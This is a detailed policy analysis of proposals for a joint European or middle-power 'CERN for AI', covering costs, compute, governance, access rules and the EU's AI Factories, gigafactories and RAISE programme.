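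Juijn and colleagues admit that the EU cannot simply take this money from its existing budget. They suggest that governments borrow jointly, as they did during the pandemic, or combine public money with investment from companies. If the EU borrows, the developer has to earn enough to repay the loans. Juijn and colleagues also want to spend its income on further research, and Reddel and Pataki would also pay dividends to the participating countries and firms. The repayments, research and dividends would all depend on income from models that do not exist yet.

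In a Science|Business article on the EU's planned AI gigafactories, an analyst named Hess recommends a more cautious approach, starting with modest computing capacity and expanding it as the technology requires, to avoid idle machines. Juijn and colleagues think this is riskier. They argue that in a market where the best model wins most of the customers, a cheap but inferior model earns almost nothing. That argument is strongest for general-purpose models and much weaker for early research on neglected methods, where a small experiment can show whether a larger one is worth paying for.

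If the developer failed, Juijn and colleagues propose recovering most of the infrastructure investment by renting out the chips. Excluding research staff, the machine would cost about €27 billion over three years. To cover this at 80% use, tenants would have to pay about €6.40 per hour for each superchip, or €3.20 per AI chip. The price would have to stay near that level for three years while newer chips came onto the market. The fallback would be safer if the developer gave up early, but a research institution with 3,000 employees and a dozen or more member governments is unlikely to do that.

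### Two research tracks and a reserve for basic research

Petropoulos and colleagues modelled half of the institution on ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Programme Directors would choose an ambitious problem and give grants to teams at universities and companies that might solve it. A candidate would have three months to refine the plan and defend it before independent experts, and the programme would then run for five to seven years. Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if only about 10% of programmes met their goals, provided that the successes were important enough.

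The other half would be permanent teams in the developer's own laboratory. They would do work that is too sensitive to share, such as research on cyberattacks, and work that takes years of experience, such as training very large models. ARPA avoids permanent researchers so that it can move quickly between problems. That makes ARPA a poor model for a frontier developer, whose engineers learn from each training run how to do the next.

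The two tracks also solve a political problem, which is that a single laboratory benefits its host country much more than the others. Grants and partner institutions would give several countries some of the research without spreading the frontier training team across Europe.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* reserves at least 25% of both compute and staff spending for foundational research, which covers how models work and how to make them reliable. The rule is meant to stop managers from shifting resources towards products and quick successes, a realistic concern for a developer that must earn its own income. If the rule applied evenly across the whole machine, foundational research would have at least 50,000 superchips, more than the 40,000 on one of the five campuses.

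The remaining 150,000 superchips would support three other areas: scaling up promising methods into large models, applications such as managing electricity grids, and new hardware. The claim to competitive compute depends on using all 200,000 superchips together, but the research plan divides them among many projects. A training run that needed the whole machine would interrupt all the other work. The developer could alternate between such runs and the separate projects, but it would then be competitive only for part of the year.

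### Who would get what

The founding members would be the countries of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay the most and could use the most sensitive models. Countries that the founders trust less, or that cannot pay as much, could become partial members.

| Participant | Contribution | What it gets |
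|---|---|---|
| Full member | The largest payments | A vote, access to sensitive models and a share of the benefits |
| Partial member | Smaller payments | Models over the cloud and non-sensitive research |
| Firm | Money, staff or data for a programme | Part of the intellectual property, or a licence to run a model |
| Outside academic | Research within a programme | Grants, open models and datasets |
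| Tenant | Rent | Spare chips, when there are any |

Academics would have a weaker position under this plan than in a laboratory for researchers. They could propose a programme or join one, even from a non-member country if they followed strict security rules. But the plan does not guarantee them a share of machine time for their own projects, and the developer would rent out chips only when it had more than it needed.

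Firms could advise but not vote. Each full member would appoint a political representative to the board, and a country's voting power would depend partly on how much it invested. The largest contributors would therefore have the most influence over which models the developer released. Juijn and colleagues want a system of shares that favours smaller countries while encouraging larger ones to invest more. Petropoulos and colleagues do not settle how to reconcile such a system with weighted voting.

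Access to a finished model would depend on how dangerous it was:

- **Open weights.** The developer would begin by publishing its models, so that small firms could build on them without paying for training.
- **Licences.** If a model was too risky to publish, approved firms could receive the weights in return for funding research. They could adapt the model and sell services based on it.
- **Hosted service.** The developer would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and run them for customers itself.

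The more successful the developer is, the less this arrangement helps the public. A European model that caught up with the best American ones would probably be too capable to publish under these rules, so small firms would have to pay for it. If it was also too dangerous to license, the developer would need to serve every customer on its own machine. At the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI, 100 million users would occupy almost a tenth of the chips. Petropoulos and colleagues expect this service to earn a lot of money, perhaps more than the research costs, but the researchers would lose the use of the chips that run it.

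Licences also require good security. Juijn and colleagues use a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 might stop the most important operations of the best state hackers. They would protect open research at levels 1 and 2 and sensitive research at levels 3 and 4. They call for level 3 protection of the weights as an immediate priority. That would stop criminal gangs, but they expect a project of this size to attract level 4 attacks, which include ordinary operations by leading state agencies. Every licensed firm would need the same protection.

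### The legal form, speed and bureaucracy

The think tank commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing European bodies as legal models. It recommended a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run a research programme with public and private partners. A Joint Undertaking can accept money from the EU, national governments and companies, sell products and set its own salaries. Non-EU countries can join, and its board can distribute profits among the members.

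The Centre rejected a treaty organisation like CERN mainly because it would take too long to set up. By Seifert's account, CERN's founding states took almost four and a half years to get from the first public proposal in December 1949 to a ratified convention. If its speed doubled every nine months, the leading AI supercomputer would become 64 times faster in that time. By contrast, EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's public supercomputers, was operating ten months after the European Commission proposed it.

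Irgens and Hoos draw the opposite conclusion from CERN's history. They believe that its treaty gave it the stability to plan for decades and that relying on public money alone protected it from private interests. They also point out that each CERN member appoints a scientist to the governing council alongside a political delegate. Petropoulos and colleagues want only political representatives, because they think a neutral-looking board would just hide governments' influence. The choice depends partly on the institution's purpose, because a research centre can wait a few years for a permanent foundation, while an institution competing with companies cannot.

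EuroHPC's difficulty in hiring is also a warning for the proposed developer. Petropoulos and colleagues report that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional staff by the end of 2023, for a total of 36. They blame unclear responsibilities and restrictions on hiring that EuroHPC had accepted voluntarily, and conclude that a new Joint Undertaking could avoid them. The law allows this, but governments would have to agree to pay AI engineers far more than their own officials. The developer would need more than eighty times as many employees as EuroHPC had, and many of them would have offers from American companies.

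Matteo Cinelli, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, counts fragmentation and bureaucracy among the biggest risks to the EU's AI plans. He told Research Professional News that if the EU's gigafactories became slow, centralised institutions with limited access, they would "just be expensive, inefficient projects". His warning applies equally to a central developer. In response to concerns like these, Petropoulos and colleagues would give Programme Directors control over their own grants and partnerships. The five top managers would report to the board only once a quarter and would need its permission to add layers of management.

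These rules would make everyday research faster, but important decisions would still involve several bodies. One expert board would check whether the institution was keeping to its purpose, another would advise on the release of models, and each programme would have its own panel. The member states' representatives would then vote on significant releases, and major decisions would require a weighted supermajority. There are good reasons for public control over a dangerous model, but such a developer would struggle to keep up with companies that can release a new model without asking a dozen or more governments.

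During 2025, the think tank adapted its plan to what the Commission was prepared to build. In its response to the Commission's call for evidence, it proposed that RAISE, the EU's new virtual institute for AI in science, become an independent Joint Undertaking and house the research arm. Researchers could start on rented chips and smaller public machines, and later use the EU's share of the gigafactories. That would save the cost of a separate machine, but the developer would lose control over when it could train models.

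The Commission presented its strategy for RAISE in October. In *The RAISE trilemma*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, Reddel objected that the strategy had too many aims. He wanted the EU to choose between computing time for academics, an ARPA-style agency and a real frontier laboratory. The think tank warned that the laboratory would need far more money than the next long-term EU budget could provide, and much sooner. It also expected member states and companies to control at least 83% of the compute in the gigafactories, leaving at most 17% for RAISE and all the EU's other users.

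## What the European Union has funded and who may use it

In her political guidelines of July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". She also promised start-ups and industry new supercomputing capacity within 100 days, through an AI Factories initiative.

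Only the promise to researchers mentioned CERN. The EU's scientific advisers took that promise as support for the distributed institute they had proposed. European Interest quotes their chair, Nicole Grobert, as pleased to see it "gaining traction". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens complain that the Commission has since applied the CERN comparison to a series of large data centres and to a bundle of research grants.

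The EU now funds three programmes. AI Factories add AI machines and support staff to the EU's public supercomputing centres. AI gigafactories will be much larger industrial data centres where the EU buys computing time. The third programme, RAISE (the Resource for AI Science in Europe), developed from the research council.

### AI Factories

EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for public supercomputers, oversees the AI Factories. Its legal basis is Article 187 of the EU treaty, which the Centre for Future Generations also chose for its proposed developer. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU can contribute up to €4.12 billion to EuroHPC if the participating countries at least match its contribution. That sum has to pay for conventional supercomputers and quantum technology as well as the AI Factories.

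EuroHPC chose the first seven AI factories in late 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites* lists five new machines (in Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Sweden), an upgrade in Spain and a factory in Greece, at a total cost of €1.5 billion. The EU is paying half of that, according to European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU*. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the network had grown to 19 factories and 13 "antennas", which help small companies use the factories.

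The most powerful AI Factory machine is JUPITER in Germany, with the computing power of about 24,000 H100 chips. In November 2026 it was still among the ten fastest systems in the TOP500 ranking, which most private AI clusters do not enter. Reddel and Pataki called their planned 200,000 superchips an order of magnitude more ambitious than the AI Factories. Those superchips would have about forty times the computing power of JUPITER alone.

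EuroHPC allocates between 35% and 50% of the capacity of its machines, depending on the system, and the host countries use the rest, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Up to 30% of EuroHPC's share can go to industrial innovation, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025), which represents AI and robotics organisations. On a machine where EuroHPC controls half the capacity, companies could therefore get up to 15% of the total through this track.

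Companies and scientists apply separately for computing time. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* and *Access calls for AI Factories*, from Finland's LUMI supercomputing centre, describe the three access modes for companies. Companies request time in GPU-hours; one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.

| Access mode | Intended applicants | Size and length | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
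| Playground | Small firms and beginners | Small tests | Access within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours, at most 3 months | Approval within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Firms with large AI projects | Over 50,000 GPU-hours, at most 1 year | Two deadlines a month |
| AI for Science | Universities, public bodies, firms in EU-funded projects | 6 months | A deadline about every 2 months, access within a month after it |

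Access through these calls is free for both companies and universities. For machines acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* also lists eligible countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Tunisia. They qualify through their association with an EU research programme, a route that American universities do not have on their own.

### A university group that wants a large training run

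Suppose that a group at a Belgian university wants to train a language model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹²) = 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The run would therefore take 375,000 GPU-hours, or about 16 days on 1,000 chips. That is a large run for a university, but it uses less than a thousandth of the compute Colossus could put into one run in 100 days.

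The group has to use the science track, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which is open to applicants without an EU grant. It first chooses a machine and converts its request into node-hours. A node is a unit of a supercomputer that holds several chips. With four H100s per node, the group needs about 94,000 node-hours, and more with older chips. If its preferred machine is full, EuroHPC recommends choosing another. That can mean adapting the software, since LUMI has AMD chips and Leonardo, in Italy, has Nvidia chips.

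The group has missed the 30 October 2026 deadline but can still apply by 10:00 on 11 December. EuroHPC arranges a technical review, and outside experts assess the proposal's excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. EuroHPC then makes awards in the order applications arrived, so if machine time runs short, a good proposal submitted in November may get time ahead of an excellent one submitted on the last morning.

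A successful group would have access by 11 January 2027 and keep it for six months. It would pay nothing, but it would have to acknowledge EuroHPC in its publications, help publicise the work and submit a final report.

The procedure is reasonable for a run of this size, which would use less than 1% of what half of JUPITER can deliver in six months. But if the group wanted to compete with OpenAI, half of JUPITER for the full six months would provide only about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninth of the Colossus run, and everyone else applying to EuroHPC for time on JUPITER would have to wait. EuroHPC also has an Extreme Scale mode for the largest projects, but this mode cannot allocate more than EuroHPC's share of a machine.

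### The planned gigafactories

The Council accepted in its 2026 regulation that AI Factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models". It expects the next generation of frontier models to need sites with at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the largest AI Factories. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, calls computing power on this scale a strategic necessity, according to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*.

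EuroHPC is seeking companies to build up to seven AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) divides the gigafactories into two sizes. The amounts in the table are the EU's contribution to each gigafactory, which the participating countries must at least match.

| | Medium (four planned) | Large (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
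| Minimum size at first | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 H100 equivalents |
| EU money at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum full size | 75,000 H100 equivalents | 100,000 H100 equivalents |
| Further EU money | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The familiar figure of 100,000 chips measures computing power, so a consortium could reach it with roughly 40,000 of Nvidia's faster B200 chips. Together, all seven gigafactories at their minimum full size would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of what OpenAI was using in December 2025.

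The EU could contribute up to €5 billion to the AI gigafactories. National money would bring public funding to €10 billion, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, points out that only about €1 billion of the EU's share is committed and that the chips will still be American. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034 and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC.

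The EU may pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a large gigafactory would have to spend €5.9 billion on that equipment, but EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole gigafactory, including its operation, will cost at least €4–5 billion. Unless the consortia build well above the minimum size, much of the promised EU money will remain unspent.

#### What the EU would get for its money

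The EU would be a guaranteed customer for these machines, not their owner, and would pay for computing time over five years. How much time it gets depends on the price, which has to cover buildings, electricity and staff as well as chips. At €3.20 per B200-hour, about what the Centre for Future Generations' developer would have to charge if it rented out its chips, €200 million would buy 62.5 million hours. That equals about 1,400 chips running for five years, or 9% of a large gigafactory at its initial size.

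At the same price, the EU's first €1 billion would buy about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP across all seven sites. That is enough for one and a half training runs like the Colossus example, spread over five years, if no one else used the compute. Newer chips should provide more compute per euro by 2028, but frontier training runs will also be larger.

In the first contracts, 40% of the public computing time at large sites and 50% at medium ones is for ready-made AI services, such as hosted models for public administrations and small firms, rather than for training. Researchers will share the rest with other users who develop or adapt models.

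The Belgian group would have little assurance of getting the chips it needed if it asked for a much larger run at a gigafactory. The operator has to try to give very heavy workloads a single block of chips, but only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. Commercial customers will be using the same machine. A university that had hired engineers for a training run in March might have to keep paying them until the chips became available in June.

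#### Access for companies and other countries

The Council of the European Union makes the EU's share of computing time free for public bodies, for small and growing companies working on their own innovations, and for firms in EU-funded research. Projects with EU research funding will have priority and reserved resources. Other large companies will have to buy time from the operator at commercial prices. The EU may also hold an open competition for free time to train frontier models that their developers then share widely. Of these arrangements, the competition comes closest to a joint developer, though the EU would only provide compute for the winning team to build its model.

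Users from countries associated with certain EU programmes, including Horizon Europe, can also receive computing time from the EU's share. Companies from any OECD country can join a consortium to build and run a gigafactory, but a European-controlled company must lead the consortium. Foreign users who might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests need approval from a public supervisory board to get access.

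American cloud companies can also become major customers and resell part of the capacity. The operator must screen their users, but the services they sell are exempt from the EU's rules on where data must stay. A gigafactory could therefore start with foreign cloud companies as its main customers, as long as it has a plan to attract more European ones. Having these customers makes the gigafactory easier to finance but weakens the argument that it will make Europe independent.

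#### Progress by December 2026

No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* lists the call for bids as planned for February 2026 or later. EuroHPC JU opened it on 30 July, with an original deadline of 12 November. Bids for large gigafactories closed on 3 December, but EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium ones to 4 February 2027 because some countries needed more time to approve the money in their national budgets.

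EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027. They will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating, so the first large gigafactories are likely to open in the second half of 2028. If the computing power of the leading AI supercomputer keeps growing at its recent pace, it will equal that of about 5 million H100s by September 2028. A large gigafactory at its initial minimum size would have less than 1% of that.

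### RAISE

According to Digital Watch's *European Commission launches Apply AI and AI in Science strategies*, RAISE coordinates resources for applying AI to research. It has no supercomputer or central laboratory. Hoos and Irgens describe the Commission's AI for Science initiative as largely a set of funding calls under Horizon Europe. Researchers therefore have to apply for grants under Horizon Europe's rules, and RAISE depends on that programme's legal basis and budget.

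Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports a starting budget of €107 million and an aim of more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that each superchip costs €157,500 for three years, so €107 million would pay for about 680.

On 15 October 2026, RAISE launched an online hub where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations had wanted RAISE to be the main user of the public computing time in the factories and gigafactories. A hub helps scientists find computing power but does not give RAISE computing time of its own to allocate.

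The Commission is also asking companies and foundations to donate resources such as models, computing time, data and software licences. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first to commit.

Google has offered its AI tools to 200 European researchers. The Commission will choose them from scientists with RAISE funding, according to trend.at's *Google KI für europäische Forscher verfügbar* (2026). The tools include AlphaFold 3 for studying proteins, WeatherNext for forecasting and AlphaEvolve for designing algorithms. This partly answers Koukoulopoulos's complaint about private control, since a public body decides who gets access. But Google still decides which tools to offer, and the offer reaches only about one in ten thousand of the EU's researchers.

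### Whether any of them is a CERN for AI

The four questions that distinguish the proposals give different answers for the three programmes.

| Programme | What the money buys | Who may use it | Form of access | Training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factories | Public supercomputers and support | Scientists, public bodies and companies | Machine time | Continues |
| Gigafactories | Time in industrial data centres | Public users, small firms and paying customers | Machine time and hosted models | Continues |
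| RAISE | Grants, coordination and access to donated tools | Scientists | Mostly access to models and tools | Continues |

The AI Factories are the closest to a laboratory for researchers. Scientists from many countries apply for free time on a public machine, and experts review their projects, much as at CERN. The industrial track is more like an access fund for small companies. The EU's money for the gigafactories also acts as an access fund, because it pays for reserved capacity in someone else's data centre. RAISE is a network that helps scientists find and use resources that others own. None of the three is a joint developer or would restrict training by anyone else.

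Hoos and Irgens apply a stricter test in Science|Business. They argue that the Commission's initiatives "fall far short" because CERN's success depended on six things: an international treaty, independence, a council of scientists and politicians, long-term funding, a central site, and visiting researchers who take their knowledge home. The gigafactories clearly lack independence, since companies will run them and provide most of the money. They also lack long-term funding, because most of the EU's contribution depends on a budget that governments have not yet agreed.

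The AI Factories are more useful than this criticism suggests. A chemist with six months of free access to Leonardo can do the same work whether a treaty or an EU regulation created it. But six months is too short for a research programme that needs several large training runs, each depending on the results of the last. The group would have to apply repeatedly, and its members would meanwhile look for more secure jobs.

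The European Commission has good reasons for using many sites. Its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) stresses access for researchers, public bodies and companies across the member states. Having many sites also makes it easier to raise money from governments, and eighteen member states have joined the gigafactory procurement. One site can also provide backup for another or specialise in certain kinds of work.

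This works well for hundreds of medium-sized projects, but not for frontier training. The Council recognises this in its rules, which allow a gigafactory to have several sites but require at least one to be large enough to qualify alone. The EU therefore accepts that chips must be concentrated, but its programmes do not bring researchers together in the same way. The Centre for Future Generations argues that leading AI companies made their breakthroughs by combining large machines with close-knit groups of researchers, and that Europe's fragmented resources drive its scientists to Silicon Valley, London and Beijing.

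The EU could correct this without moving its computers, because researchers at a central institute could use JUPITER or a gigafactory remotely. Paying 300 researchers an average of €200,000 each would cost €60 million a year, a little over half of RAISE's starting budget. The researchers would also need a guaranteed share of machine time, which the EU would have to take from other users or buy.

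## A joint frontier programme for countries other than the United States and China

On 24 November 2025, ten months after the Centre for Future Generations published its design for a European developer, Abecassis and 28 colleagues published a blueprint for a joint developer with a wider membership. Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting, and the co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Holger Hoos. The blueprint is for "AI bridge powers", which they define as countries that have significant talent, data and computing power but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They don't name any countries in the definition, and most other writers call roughly the same group middle powers. Most of the authors work in Europe or Canada, but one is at a South Korean university and another used to be the Indian government's principal scientific adviser.

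The blueprint is much less detailed than the Centre's plan. It does not specify a total budget, staffing plan, host city or legal form, and most of it is an argument that such a programme is necessary and possible.

### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues argue that bridge powers need a joint programme to stay sovereign, because a country that cannot build frontier models becomes either dependent or weak. If it buys them from American or Chinese suppliers, a supplier's government could copy its data, cut off the service or demand worse terms of trade, and foreign developers would choose the values built into the models. If it limits its use of foreign AI, it falls behind countries that use AI to improve their industries and armed forces. No bridge power can afford to build frontier models alone, but a group could by combining chips, researchers and data.

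Events in June 2026 illustrated the danger of dependency. The American company Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The government later lifted the order, too soon to show how much harm a long interruption would do.

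The evidence for weakness is thinner. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, discussed it in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed. Suppose American AI finds a useful material a few months before European AI does. If a factory needs 24 months to make anything from it, the head start hardly matters. But if AI also speeds up testing and manufacturing, each early product provides data for the next one, and the lead grows. The case for weakness therefore depends on how fast industry can use what AI discovers. Caffarra (2026) rejects the premise altogether in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* and ridicules predictions that Europe will be finished within five years if it has no frontier models.

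### What the frontier would cost

Abecassis and colleagues estimate future costs by extending past trends. For training, they start with the $480 million cost of Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025, and multiply by 2.4 each year. For the leading computing cluster, they start with the $3 billion of hardware used for Grok 3 and multiply by 1.9.

| $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
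| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

A partnership that bought a leading cluster every year from 2026 to 2028 would spend about $37 billion on hardware. If the trend continued, the 2030 cluster alone would cost twice that. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion post on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. However, the partnership would need to train a new version of its model every few months.

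Leicht's estimate is far higher. He told Reed that a serious attempt by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. He calls these figures educated guesses, but they are plausible. At the Centre for Future Generations' rate of €78,750 per chip, buying, housing and running 3 million chips for three years would cost about $270 billion. A fourth year, replacement chips and higher prices could account for much of the rest.

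Abecassis and colleagues estimate the price of one run and one cluster, while Leicht estimates the price of an organisation that keeps competing. His total is $125 billion a year, less than half a percent of the combined GDP of the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Leicht thinks these countries could afford it, but doubts that any treasury would fund a speculative project with no clear customers. He also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, reaching $600 billion by December 2026.

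### Whether the chips are available

The blueprint relies heavily on computers that European governments already have or plan to build. It lists Germany's JUPITER, France's Alice Recoque supercomputer (due in 2026) and five EU gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU commitments behind these assets at more than €20 billion and believe the assets could support frontier development.

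Most of this capacity will not be available to a joint programme. The first large gigafactories are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028, and they will belong to companies with their own customers. If the EU paid its maximum of 17% of the equipment costs, member countries matched it, and this money bought a proportional share of the machines, governments would control about 170,000 of the 500,000 chips in the blueprint. Subtracting the share reserved for ready-made AI services would leave around 90,000 for training. If these were H100s, they would provide about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI probably had for research and development in December 2025.

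Universities and small companies also expect to use those 90,000 chips. Governments could take computing time away from them or buy more from the operators at market prices, but the blueprint counts the chips as an existing resource without including the cost of displacing their users.

The chips would also be in several countries. Abecassis and colleagues suggest linking data centres through distributed training, and point to joint work by France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol on federated learning. In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model, so sensitive data can stay on site. But for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes and takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, while a large cluster normally updates its model every few seconds. The sites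 would need much faster connections, or would have to compress the updates or exchange them less often, which can make training less effective. The blueprint accepts that concentrated computing power will keep some advantage and proposes a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member countries.

AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* suggests finding more capacity through partnerships with Gulf states. This would conflict with the blueprint's aim of minimising the use of computers in non-member countries, unless the Gulf states joined.

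All of these machines would depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The partnership would therefore replace dependence on hosted American models with a milder dependence on American chips. The United States can end access to a hosted model in a day, whereas chips already installed keep working, though the United States could still stop the partnership from buying the next generation.

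### Keeping up with the leaders

A follower can spend less than the leaders, but it cannot fall too far behind. If the cost of leading training runs grows 2.4-fold each year, a developer that repeats each run six months later with the same methods pays 65% of what the leader is paying by then, and one that waits a year pays 42%. Better training methods would reduce these shares, but other followers would benefit from them too.

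When the blueprint appeared, American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Even Leicht's $125 billion a year would be about a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expect to spend in 2026.

Abecassis and colleagues do not think the partnership should try to match these sums. They want it to make many small, exploratory bets and a few large ones, particularly on reliability and reasoning, where they think new methods may matter more than scale. They also believe that bridge powers' data protection laws and courts would help those countries sell AI to customers such as hospitals and banks, which need systems they can control and trust. This is a sensible strategy for a research programme, but it does less to support the claim that the partnership could "reach and then track or even surpass" the frontier, because American companies can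 copy a successful method and apply it with many times more chips.

The claim about talent is also weaker than it looks. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes any who were born in Canada or France and now work in San Francisco, so it measures how many researchers the partnership could try to recruit, not how many would come. Abecassis and colleagues themselves cite Meta as a company that had plenty of chips and data but struggled because it had too few leading researchers.

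Leicht raises a practical problem that the blueprint does not discuss. Coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) already do much of the work at American developers, and the best agents are American. Researchers who moved to a European laboratory and lost access to Claude Code or Codex would work more slowly from the first day. He also expects the US government to resist the project, perhaps with tariffs or by withholding intelligence from Europe. The US government has already restricted Fable because of its cyber capabilities, so it would have little reason to export the chips for a foreign equivalent that it could not control.

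### Open models and import deals

The cheapest alternative is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their comparison of strategies, Abecassis and colleagues put these models more than six months behind closed ones, though elsewhere the blueprint mentions a lag of only three months for some capabilities. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. If a joint programme had the same delay, its members would gain little apart from control over the next model, because they could already download similar models for free.

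Abecassis and colleagues agree that open models may be good enough for many commercial uses, but give several reasons not to rely on them:

- **Licences.** Some open models come with restrictions. Meta's Llama, for example, prohibits most military uses.
- **Security.** As open models become dangerous enough to help attackers, governments will press developers to stop releasing them, and the gap with closed models will widen.
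- **Market power.** Training is expensive but serving another customer is cheap, so a few leaders may win most of the market.
- **Cost of following.** The leaders earn money to pay for their next models, while a follower needs continuous subsidies and its economy works with inferior tools.
- **Automated research.** If AI becomes as good as top experts at improving AI, whoever has the best model will pull further ahead.

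The security argument is the most convincing, and the restrictions on Mythos and Fable show that a government will act on it. However, those were closed American models, and Washington cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, although Beijing could. A country that relies on open models therefore depends on the decisions of Chinese companies and officials, but it can keep every model it has already downloaded. The licence problem is also limited, because a country can choose one of the many leading open models with permissive licences.

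The arguments about market power and the drawbacks of following are also arguments against the partnership. If only a few frontier AI developers can succeed, a late entrant without a large home market is unlikely to be one of them. If the partnership stays behind the leaders, it will need the same subsidies as any other follower and give its members the same inferior tools.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy call the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They think the right strategy for a middle power depends on this gap and on the speed of progress. If the gap is small, open models can do most of what a joint model would do. If it is large and growing, members would gain the most from a joint model but would also find it hardest to build one. They consider it more robust to control something the AI industry needs, such as a step in chipmaking, because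 this gives a country bargaining power in almost every scenario.

Other writers would combine open models with imports:

- Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, want middle powers to expand the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that gives people access over the web to the Swiss model Apertus and other open models.
- Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware. Countries would have to agree on common purchasing standards, and the United States might offer some of them separate deals to break up the group. They may also still want access to the best closed models for a few special purposes.
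- Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, recommends weaker domestic models as a reserve and several import deals for the best ones. He told Reed that only a frontier model of their own would make countries certain of access, but he expects most of them to manage with less certainty.

Chatham House describes another strategy, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. The fifteen partner countries that lost access to Mythos within two weeks would have reason to question whether such a guarantee is reliable.

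### What members and non-members would get

Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff. Their companies would have guaranteed, cheap access to the joint models and could concentrate on adapting them for particular industries. Members would also share research findings, and proponents hope the members would have more influence over international rules for AI.

The founders could distribute the models by licensing them, running them centrally for members, publishing the weights or combining these methods. Abecassis and colleagues assume licences for illustration but do not recommend a particular arrangement.

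The guarantee of access rests on shared control. The members would own the model together, so no foreign government could switch it off. The blueprint also predicts that members with different interests would rarely agree to withhold a model from everyone else. But it does not specify who would hold the weights or what would happen to a member that was outvoted or wanted to leave. If a central body in Paris ran the model for everyone, Canada would have a vote but would still depend on a foreign service. Giving every member the weights would be a stronger guarantee, but it would create the security problem that Sastry and colleagues describe and require each member to have enough chips to run the model.

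The blueprint also suggests that licensing rights and access might depend on how much each member contributed. That would encourage large contributions, but a small country that joined to escape dependency could get worse access than larger contributors.

Non-members would have no guaranteed access. Some could join as research partners, and everyone would benefit if the founders published a model, but otherwise non-members would be customers. A third source of advanced models would still help them negotiate with American and Chinese suppliers.

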